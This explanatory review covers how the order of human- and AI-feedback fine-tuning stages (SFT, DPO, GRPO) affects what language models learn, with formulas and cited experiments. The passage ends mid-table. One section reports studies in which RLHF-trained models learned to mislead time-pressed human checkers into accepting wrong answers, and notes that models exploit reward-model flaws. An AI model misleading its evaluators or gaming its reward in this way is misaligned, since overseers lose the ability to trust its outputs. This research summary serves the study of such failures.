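# Does the order of human and AI feedback change what a fine-tuned model learns?

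## What are human and AI feedback stages, and how could one test whether their order matters?

Developers train large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. Each stage uses one kind of data and one objective, and starts from the model that the previous stage produced. In the later stages, developers train the model on judgements about which answers are good. Human feedback comes from people, who write example answers, compare two answers or correct a bad one. AI feedback is the same kinds of signal from another AI model, which often works from written principles or examples.

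A developer who has both human and AI feedback must decide which to train on first. An order effect is a difference in the final model caused only by the order in which the same stages run. Researchers have seldom swapped the human and AI feedback stages while keeping everything else the same, so it is still mostly unknown whether they produce an order effect.

### From text predictor to assistant

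In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from an enormous body of text. Nobody judges its answers at this stage, and it continues text more than it answers questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a strong pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

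Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to answer prompts by training it to imitate good answers that developers have collected. People used to write these answers, but now a stronger model usually does. In the chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert judges that machine-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones at this stage, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

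Imitation needs somebody to produce a good answer, but recognizing one is often easier. The next step therefore collects comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer.

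An AI judge can do the same job. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had one open model write two candidate answers to each prompt. A larger one compared them 32 times, with the candidates in random order, and the majority vote became the label. Whether human or AI feedback is better is less settled at this step. Lambert reports that academic work finds AI comparisons about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

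Developers can then train a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score and afterwards stands in for the original judge. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser). The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ for this prompt. The function $r$ gives each answer a score, and $\sigma$ converts any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, with $e \approx 2.718$. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If $y_w$ leads by one point, it is about 0.73, and if it leads by two, about 0.88. Training adjusts $r$ to make the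 choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A reward model can be trained on human and AI labels together. In Constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic, people labelled which answers were helpful and a model labelled which were harmless (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

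In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that score well. A reward model is an imperfect copy of its judge, though, and a language model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the flaws in the copy. Developers therefore charge a penalty for drifting, and maximize

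$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy, typically the model produced by SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over answers that the model in training generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

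Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun go through the derivation. The best possible solution of the penalized problem is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute. Write $g(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the copy was frozen:

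$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO then trains on the comparisons directly, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over the comparisons in the dataset. A positive $g(y)$ means that training has made the answer more probable than it is under the frozen copy, and a negative $g(y)$ means less probable. At the first step the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. The loss falls as the winner's $g$ rises relative to the loser's.

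The frozen copy matters for questions of order. If a developer runs two DPO stages in a row and uses the output of the first as the reference for the second, the second stage penalizes the model for moving away from that output.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt from the current model, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The scores can come from a reward model, an AI judge, or a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. If the answers in a group are all alike, their scores are alike too, and the model learns little from them. An earlier stage that makes a model's answers very uniform can therefore make a later GRPO stage less effective.

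### The intended concept and its rivals

The judgements matter only as evidence of the rule the developers have in mind, the intended concept. But a finite set of labels always fits other rules too.

Suppose, for example, that developers want a model to be honest, meaning that its answers are correct and admit doubt where there is reason for it. In many ordinary comparisons, the honest answer also sounds more confident, because a capable model that knows the answer gives it directly while a weaker one hedges and gets it wrong. A model trained on such pairs could equally well learn to be honest or to sound confident, and the developers couldn't tell which from the labels.

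*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) says a competent reward model should rank four kinds of answer in this order, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. These form six pairs, and the two rules can be compared on each.

| The two answers | Choice under "be honest" | Choice under "sound confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correct, hedged correct | Direct correct | Direct correct |
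| Direct correct, hedged wrong | Direct correct | Direct correct |
| Direct correct, direct wrong | Direct correct | No preference |
| Hedged correct, hedged wrong | Hedged correct | No preference |
| Hedged correct, direct wrong | Hedged correct | Direct wrong |
| Hedged wrong, direct wrong | Hedged wrong | Direct wrong |

The rules give different answers only in the last two rows. The South African pair belongs to the fifth row, and the human judge got it right. If a dataset has few pairs on which the rules differ, the rule the model learns may depend on chance or on what it already picked up in an earlier stage, so the order of the stages could matter.

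Some existing reward models do favor confident answers. Fein and colleagues tested five, some of them near the top of the public rankings, and all five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Because these were finished reward models, we can't tell from this result whether the bias came from human or AI feedback.

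Human feedback can reward answers for sounding convincing even when they are wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers found with those the researchers found by careful checking. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the answer was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning against a reward built on human preferences. The models got no better at the tasks but became better at persuading people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer. The rate at which these people accepted wrong answers rose by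 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

This complicates Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data the reverse. Enough labels will average out noise but not bias, so the rule would favour people as the more trustworthy source given a large enough sample. The rule may hold overall, but human judges under time pressure also have a bias about confidence, so a stage of human feedback doesn't necessarily give feedback about the intended concept.

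### Three arrangements and two intuitions

In the human-first arrangement, the model trains on human labels to set the initial direction, then on a much larger volume of AI labels. In the AI-first arrangement, most of the training uses cheap AI labels, and people then correct the resulting errors. The interleaved arrangement either alternates the two sources in short rounds or pools them in one stage. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a pooled version, in which people label a selected set of comparisons, a model supplies probabilities for the rest, and DPO training uses all of them together. If the pooled examples arrive in random order, neither source comes first, so pooling is a useful baseline for the human-first and AI-first arrangements.

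None of the arrangements fully separates human from AI feedback, because the AI judge has normally been trained on human feedback itself, and people write the principles it applies. "AI first" therefore describes only the order of stages in one model's training run.

The earlier feedback stage may have more influence than the later one, an order effect known as a primacy effect. The first stage could settle how the model represents a problem and which answers it tends to give, leaving later stages only to refine them. Some support comes from an experiment on the timing of training data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small models on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task and tested them on combinations that mixed cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere. Of 278 ordinary models,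 62 generalized to some degree. Yang and Park also pretrained models without facts relating the two groups of cities, and supplied those facts afterwards. None of 25 such runs generalized, though five or six typically would have if late facts had worked as well as early ones. Because the experiment used tiny models and did not test human or AI feedback, it shows only that a primacy effect is possible.

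The other intuition, late correction, is that the last stage should have the clearest effect (a recency effect), because training changes the weights to fit the current data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found support for both intuitions. They used SFT to give models a political leaning, then trained them further on opinions balanced between the two sides. A second round of SFT removed the leaning whatever its strength, while DPO on the same balanced mixture left most of it in place. The study compared training methods and did not directly test human and AI judges, but it makes a universal answer look unlikely.

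### What a fair test would hold fixed

To test whether order matters, an experimenter could start from one model and prepare two sets of comparisons, one labelled by people and the other by an AI judge. One copy of the model would train on the human set and then the AI set, and a second copy would train on the same sets in reverse order. Both copies would have the same objective, the same number of training steps, and matching learning-rate schedules in the first stage and in the second. The experimenter would then repeat both runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance details such as how the examples are shuffled.

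Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, lay out the statistics for experiments of this type. Applied to feedback, the quantity to estimate is

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[M\big(f_s^{\,H \to A}\big) - M\big(f_s^{\,A \to H}\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the number of seeds, $f_s^{\,H \to A}$ is the model that seed $s$ produces with human feedback first, $f_s^{\,A \to H}$ is the model that the same seed produces with AI feedback first, and $M$ is a score on a fixed set of test questions. Pairing the runs by seed removes some of the random variation from the comparison. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps a running record of recent updates, and the experimenter has to either keep that record between stages in both runs or reset it in both.

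Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds, or three where runs are expensive, with confidence intervals. But with five pairs, a standard t-interval has a margin of about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, so the experiment would miss any order effect smaller than that standard deviation. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that order is irrelevant. To show that, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers set in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then show that the whole plausible range of differences falls within that limit.

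One random seed is too few to test whether order matters. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) compared a planned sequence of training steps with a random one, using the same model and pool of examples. The random sequence mostly matched the planned one's best results but was less stable. At one step, its mean score was 0.142, compared with 0.215 for the planned sequence. The paper tested only one random sequence and acknowledges that it may have been unusually lucky or unlucky.

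The choice of $M$ matters at least as much. In Yang and Park's experiment, the final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band, and the median model scored 0.89 on familiar cases of the new task. On the unfamiliar combinations, the models' scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A test of feedback order could miss a difference of that size if it used only ordinary questions, so it should include the last two rows of the table, where honesty and confidence point to different answers. Yang and Park also found that the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, so five consistent repetitions on one pretrained model could still give a result that doesn't hold for another. A careful experimenter would repeat the swap on several pretrained models.

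Which order should work better depends on whether the human or AI labels are closer to the intended concept. If the human labels are closer, a recency effect predicts that AI-first does better, and a primacy effect predicts that human-first does better. If the AI labels are closer, the predictions are reversed. So it helps to also record how often the final model agrees with each set of labels on cases where the two sets differ.

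### Where comparisons go wrong

A difference in judge quality is the easiest thing to mistake for an effect of order. If AI-first training produces the better model, the reason could be that human feedback came last, or that the better labels came last, whoever made them. Repeating the swap with two equally accurate judges would separate these explanations. Human feedback also varies in quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset produced much worse models than another, even after cleaning. The final evaluation can be biased too, because language models tend to rate their own answers more highly. An AI grader related to the AI judge could therefore favour whichever model was trained on that judge's feedback last. Testing the models on questions with known correct answers avoids this problem.

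A test of order can give the human and AI stages equal budgets or equal numbers of labels, but not both, because human labels cost far more. Banerjee and colleagues put a human comparison at $1.30 and an AI comparison on helpfulness at about one cent. At those prices, equal budgets make the AI stage about 130 times longer, so it could dominate from either position because of its length alone. Equal numbers of labels avoid this problem but require a split of the budget that no developer would choose. In their experiments, human data never beat AI data at equal cost. It became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, whereas AI data stopped improving results within a few hundred dollars. Pooling the two sources at $13,000 generally did worse than using the better source alone, but the experiments did not vary the order of the sources.

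When people write demonstrations for SFT and an AI judge supplies comparisons for DPO, the feedback source is confounded with the training method, because swapping the stages also swaps the order of the methods. A subtler confound affects Liu, Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated an imbalance of opinions less than GRPO followed by DPO. In that part of the study, the earlier stages used balanced data and only the final stage used imbalanced data. The two sequences therefore differed both in order and in which method trained the model on the imbalanced data.

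The last confound, staleness, may not have a clean solution. Comparisons work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the current model. Lambert, in the chapter *Preference Data*, describes human comparisons arriving in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and going to waste if the team can't use them promptly. In a two-stage experiment, the first stage changes the model, so comparisons collected beforehand are stale by the second. The experimenter can accept this and use fixed answers, which keeps the examples identical in both sequences. Or they can generate new answers before the second stage and have them judged, which is closer to what developers do, but then the two sequences train on different examples.

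Fresh labels also cost a lot more. At $1.30 per comparison, a set of 10,000 human comparisons costs $13,000. With five seeds per order and fixed answers, one set serves every run. With fresh answers, the human-first runs can still share a set because they all start from the same model, but each of the five AI-first runs needs its own because each reaches the human stage with a different model. The six sets cost $78,000, not counting any repetition on a second pretrained model.

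## Why can the same feedback in a different order produce a different model?

Swapping two training stages changes the model that each stage starts from. In a simple calculation, the feedback that comes last then has more influence. But in language models, the feedback that came first can keep its influence, because the model writes many of the answers that judges later compare and because training often penalizes it for moving away from an earlier version.

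### An illustration with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. The human labels fit best when $\theta$ is 1.0, and the AI labels fit best when it is 0.6. Each training stage moves $\theta$ 80% of the way to the value that best fits its labels.

If human feedback comes first, $\theta$ rises to 0.8, which is 0.2 above the value that fits the AI labels. The AI stage closes 80% of this gap, so $\theta$ ends at 0.64. If AI feedback comes first, $\theta$ rises to 0.48. The human stage then closes 80% of the remaining gap of 0.52, so $\theta$ ends at 0.896. Both runs use the same labels and the same amount of training.

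For the general case, let $h$ and $a$ be the fractions of the gap that the human and AI stages close, $t_H$ and $t_A$ the values that fit their labels, and $\theta_0$ the starting value. Then

$$\theta_{H \to A} = (1-h)(1-a)\,\theta_0 + h(1-a)\,t_H + a\,t_A$$

$$\theta_{A \to H} = (1-h)(1-a)\,\theta_0 + a(1-h)\,t_A + h\,t_H$$

and the difference between the two is

$$\theta_{H \to A} - \theta_{A \to H} = h\,a\,(t_A - t_H)$$

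With the numbers above, this is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times (0.6 - 1.0) = -0.256$. The result doesn't depend on the starting value. Order makes no difference if the two sets of labels agree, and it matters most when both stages are strong and their labels are far apart.

This model can only produce a recency effect, whatever the values of $h$ and $a$. The human target has a weight of $h$ if human feedback comes last and $h(1-a)$, which is never larger than $h$, if it comes first. The same holds for the AI target.

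A second parameter might control whether the model admits doubt about medical questions. If the AI labels contain no information about this parameter, its $a$ is 0, and it ends at its human value of 0.8 in either order. Human-first training therefore loses human feedback only where the AI labels contradict it.

Pooling the two sources would avoid this dependence on order. If the same training alternates between human and AI labels in very small steps, $\theta$ ends at 0.768, exactly halfway between the results of the two sequences. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem with running DPO and then SFT. Some weights work well for both objectives, but training in sequence doesn't reach them because each phase optimizes only one objective.

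### From one parameter to a network

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) derives the equivalent formula for a network with any number of weights. After one small training step on each source,

$$\theta_{H \to A} - \theta_{A \to H} \approx \eta^2\,\big(C_A\,g_H - C_H\,g_A\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_H$ and $g_A$ are the gradients (slopes) of the human and AI losses at the starting point, and the matrices $C_H$ and $C_A$ describe how each slope changes as the weights move. If both losses are simple bowls in one parameter, the formula reduces to $h\,a\,(t_A - t_H)$. In a network, order matters to the extent that a step on one source moves the weights in directions that change the slope of the other. If the AI loss is flat in every direction that matters to the human loss, and the reverse, both terms vanish.

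Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third, where chance accuracy is 50%. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for SFT and 98.9% for DPO. With 20 steps on each, it was right 73.1% and 72.2% of the time, and in a separate set of trials with Llama models, accuracy fell to 65.3% at 50 steps. Most of these tests trained only 1–2% of the model's weights. These results are good evidence that order effects are systematic, but a real feedback stage can run for hundreds of steps or more, and by then the starting slopes don't predict the better order reliably.

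The optimizer also makes training depend on order. With plain gradient steps, the order effect scales with $\eta^2$, so steps ten times smaller should make it a hundred times smaller. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) finds that when the optimizer keeps a record of recent updates, as standard optimizers do, the effect shrinks only in proportion to the step size. A low learning rate therefore reduces the order effect less than the formula predicts.

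The formula also can't describe a loss with many separate valleys. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that for a convex loss, which has a single valley, the order of the training batches doesn't affect the final solution. The one-parameter toy case is convex but still depends on order, because training switches to a different loss halfway through and never returns to the first. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so order can determine which valley training ends up in. If an early stage leads the model into one valley and a later stage only moves it to the lowest point there, the early stage has the larger influence.

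### How an earlier stage can keep its influence

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model actually produces. If an answer has probability $p$ and the algorithm draws $k$ samples, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.30, that answer appears at least once in 8 samples 94% of the time. If the probability is 0.01, the answer appears about 8% of the time, and reaching 94% would take around 284 samples. Later reinforcement learning may therefore never sample the rarer answer on a given prompt.

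Suppose an AI-feedback stage has made careful, hedged answers rare. People who later compare samples from the model will mostly be choosing between two confident answers. They may pick the better one every time without ever being able to express a preference for a hedged answer. The first stage still influences the model because it narrowed the choices available in the second, and the same happens when the human stage comes first.

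The effect is weaker for a general habit than for one particular answer. If a model has a 1% chance of hedging in each answer to 1,000 prompts, about 77 of the groups of 8 will contain a hedged answer, and rewarding those answers can make hedging more likely on the other prompts too. If the chance is one in 100,000, the probability of seeing any hedged answer across the 1,000 prompts is about 8%.

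*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on answers from outside, which can introduce behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce itself, from training on the model's own samples (on-policy training), which improves behaviour it already shows. So people who write answers in a later stage can bring back behaviour that an earlier stage removed, while people who only compare samples may not be able to.

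Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the role of sampling with three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models performed every separate skill reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of earlier supervision on complete solutions made large gains possible. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a related failure in search tasks, where reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand lowered the share of outputs in a valid format and increased the share that were cut off.

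A second mechanism is DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, and its effect depends on which checkpoint serves as the reference. Recall that the ideal solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}$. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the scores implied by the human and AI comparisons. If each stage uses the model it starts from as its reference, two ideal stages give

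$$\pi_{H \to A} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{\,r_H/\beta}\, e^{\,r_A/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{A \to H}$$

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the order of feedback has no effect. But if both stages keep $\pi_0$ as the reference, human-first training ideally ends at $\pi_0\,e^{\,r_A/\beta}$, which doesn't depend on the human feedback.

For example, suppose a hedged and a confident answer start out equally likely. Human feedback favours the hedged answer by $2\beta$, and AI feedback favours the confident one by $\beta$. The table gives the final probability of the hedged answer.

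| Reference in the second stage | Human, then AI | AI, then human |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27% | 88% |
| Output of the first stage | 73% | 73% |
| Output of the first stage, with $\beta$ doubled in the second stage | 82% | 50% |

The first row shows an extreme recency effect and the second a tie. The third shows a primacy effect, since each kind of feedback has more influence when it comes first. So updating the reference protects the earlier stage, but for that stage to outweigh the later one, something else must also change, such as a stronger penalty in the later stage. The formula may also explain why DPO on balanced opinions left most of a political leaning in place in the experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues, since balanced comparisons imply equal scores, which leave the reference model unchanged.

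Order can matter because real training stops short of the ideal solution and the model uses the same weights to produce different answers. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human comparisons about helpfulness and about harmlessness, in both orders, updating the reference model at each stage. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

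| Order | Final accuracy on harmlessness | Final accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 59.7% | 55.4% |

The model did slightly better on both harmlessness and helpfulness when it trained on harmlessness first. The gaps were about two points, which is close to the predicted tie and small enough that they might not appear if the experiment were repeated. In both orders, though, the second stage weakened what the model had learned in the first. Accuracy on harmlessness fell from 67.0% after the helpfulness stage, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1% after the harmlessness stage.

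Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second-stage updates were almost at right angles to the earlier objective. This resembles the case of the parameter about which the AI labels contain no information, except that here the earlier preference still faded. A later stage can evidently weaken what a model learned before without pushing directly against it, so the effects of feedback that the later labels don't cover are probably less lasting than the one-parameter picture implies.

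The sampling problem gets worse when a model's outputs become less diverse. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on one dominant kind of output, according to research reviewed in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Too much SFT can also make a model hard to change. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate app screens, using one to five passes of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model with one pass started with lower rewards but learned faster and settled at the highest reward. The paper attributes this to that model's diverse outputs and lack of entrenched habits. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure an order effect, because it varied the length of SFT and not its position.

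Features that form early could matter even if the answers stay diverse. In Yang and Park's experiment on city facts, which used tiny models, connections supplied late never had the effect of connections supplied early. In feedback training, a likely mechanism involves comparisons that fit more than one rule. When a reward model learns from a pair, the strength of the push is one minus the probability it already gives to the correct choice. A new model gives 0.5, so the push is 0.5. A model that learned earlier to favour confident answers might already give 0.95 to a direct, correct answer over a hedged, wrong one, so the push is only 0.05. Most ordinary pairs would barely change the old rule. Pairs in which the confident answer is wrong and the hedged one is right would push hard against it, so how long the early rule lasts depends on how many of those pairs the later stage contains.

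### Evidence from models trained to reason

Three larger studies show how much one training stage can alter the results of the next. All three measure reasoning ability on maths and sometimes science problems with checkable answers. They don't directly measure values, and none of them swaps human and AI judges.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to simply reversing the order of training in *SRFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on solutions written by a stronger model and with reinforcement learning (GRPO), in both orders. They averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks.

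| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |

The two orders differ by 15.1 points, and SFT after reinforcement learning ended 9.9 points below SFT alone. Simple recency can't explain the second result, because in the one-parameter model a strong last stage ends near its own target wherever it starts.

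Fu and colleagues explain this result through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Reinforcement learning left the model nearly deterministic. When SFT began, entropy rose sharply and accuracy fell sharply. Entropy levelled off after about 90 steps, but the model was still performing poorly. They conclude that reinforcement learning had reduced the model's capacity to learn from further training. The size of the benefit from the better order is less certain. In the table above, adding reinforcement learning after SFT improves the score by 5.2 points, but elsewhere in the paper it improves it by only 0.2, from 54.3 to 54.5. The shortfall from the reverse order is much larger than this discrepancy.

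If the first stage affects how well the second one works, the first stage's own test scores may be a bad way to choose between versions of it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using more than a million GPU hours. They trained three models of up to 12 billion parameters with many versions of SFT, followed each with GRPO using 16 samples per question, and tested the results on seven maths benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

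Repeated data was one reason a model could score higher after SFT but lower after reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, a model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower after SFT than one trained on fewer, repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. A little repetition usually did no harm, and two passes over half the examples generally beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. But heavy repetition raised Qwen3-4B's score after SFT and lowered its score after reinforcement learning.

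The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts was a better predictor. When Kang and colleagues compared SFT datasets, the ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the final ranking for Llama3-8B and 0.98 for Mistral-NeMo-12B, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for ordinary accuracy. We would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers that the model can already produce occasionally. SFT always came first, so the study measures how the first stage affects the second, not the effect of changing their order. Still, it suggests that the model that looks best after the first feedback stage may not be the best after the second.

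Diversity isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines SFT and reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model scores every token. The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-14B. Accuracy is an average over six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

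When reinforcement learning came first, the student reached 38.5%, then fell to 28.4% during distillation. An unprepared student finished distillation at 29.2%, so distillation had erased the earlier gain, much as a strong last stage does in the one-parameter model. The student's accuracy fell even though it kept getting closer to the teacher, which scored about 42%. A short SFT stage on the teacher's solutions helped far less at first than reinforcement learning did, but students prepared this way finished distillation at around 35%, about six points above the unprepared student.

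Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave a final accuracy of 38.5–43.1%, at least ten points higher than the reverse order. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the order of the training stages. The comparison isn't an exact swap, because the stage lengths and the problems used for each method also changed.

In a closer comparison that kept the last stage the same, students prepared with SFT began reinforcement learning with about the same accuracy as those prepared with distillation, or slightly higher, but finished lower, at 33.4–36.8%. Their starting entropy also overlapped, so a loss of diversity, at least as measured by entropy, doesn't explain the gap. The ranges come from students taken at different points in the first stage, not from repeated random seeds. Two smaller students showed the same ranking, but their distilled versions also started ahead.

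In a side experiment, Acikgoz and colleagues changed the order of the feedback sources but kept the methods the same. They saved four versions of the teacher at successive points in its own reinforcement learning, and trained a smaller student on each in turn, using SFT and then distillation each time. When the teachers went from least to most trained, the student reached 21.4% on four maths benchmarks, the best final result of the schedules they tried. In the opposite order, it scored 19.8% after the first round and didn't keep improving. They ran each order only once, and many answers hit the length limit. The better order also put the strongest teacher last, so a recency effect could explain its result without any benefit from gradual progression.

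## Does reordering fine-tuning stages change the values a model learns?

Reordering can change how strongly a model takes on the opinions in its training data. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that after SFT, models trained with GRPO and then DPO exaggerated an imbalance of opinions about three times as much as models trained with DPO and then GRPO. Much of that gap probably comes from which method handled the imbalanced data, and it nearly disappears on questions that the training didn't cover. All the labels came from opinion surveys, so the experiments don't test the order of human and AI feedback.

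### Training on a known mixture of opinions

The opinions came from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center put to a panel of Americans between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They treated each group's most common answer to a question as its opinion and kept only the questions on which the two groups' opinions fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. On many of these questions, the spread of answers within the two groups was quite similar, so using only the most common answer makes the groups look further apart than they are.

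Half of the questions were used for training, in 25 reworded versions each, and the other half were held out for testing. Each dataset came in eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of ten percentage points. At 60% Democratic, for example, SFT trained the model to imitate the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples and the Republican answer in the rest, and in DPO the Democratic answer was labeled as the better one in 60% of the pairs. In GRPO, a target answer was drawn at random each time a question was used, with a 60% chance of it being the Democratic one, and the model was rewarded for each of its eight sampled answers that matched the target option.

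The researchers trained three pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always came first because the pretrained models couldn't answer in the right format. Before fine-tuning, they picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. In the main experiment, every stage except the last used a balanced mixture.

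Two scores describe the result. If $p$ is the first group's share of the training answers, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's answer, then

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model agrees with the two groups equally often. A positive amplification score means the model is more lopsided than its data. Llama trained with SFT, GRPO and then DPO had an agreement score of 0.77 when the last stage was 60% Democratic, so its amplification was 0.17. With DPO before GRPO, even an 80% Democratic last stage produced an agreement score of only 0.74 and an amplification of −0.06.

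### DPO and GRPO in both orders

The table gives average amplification in percentage points, over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
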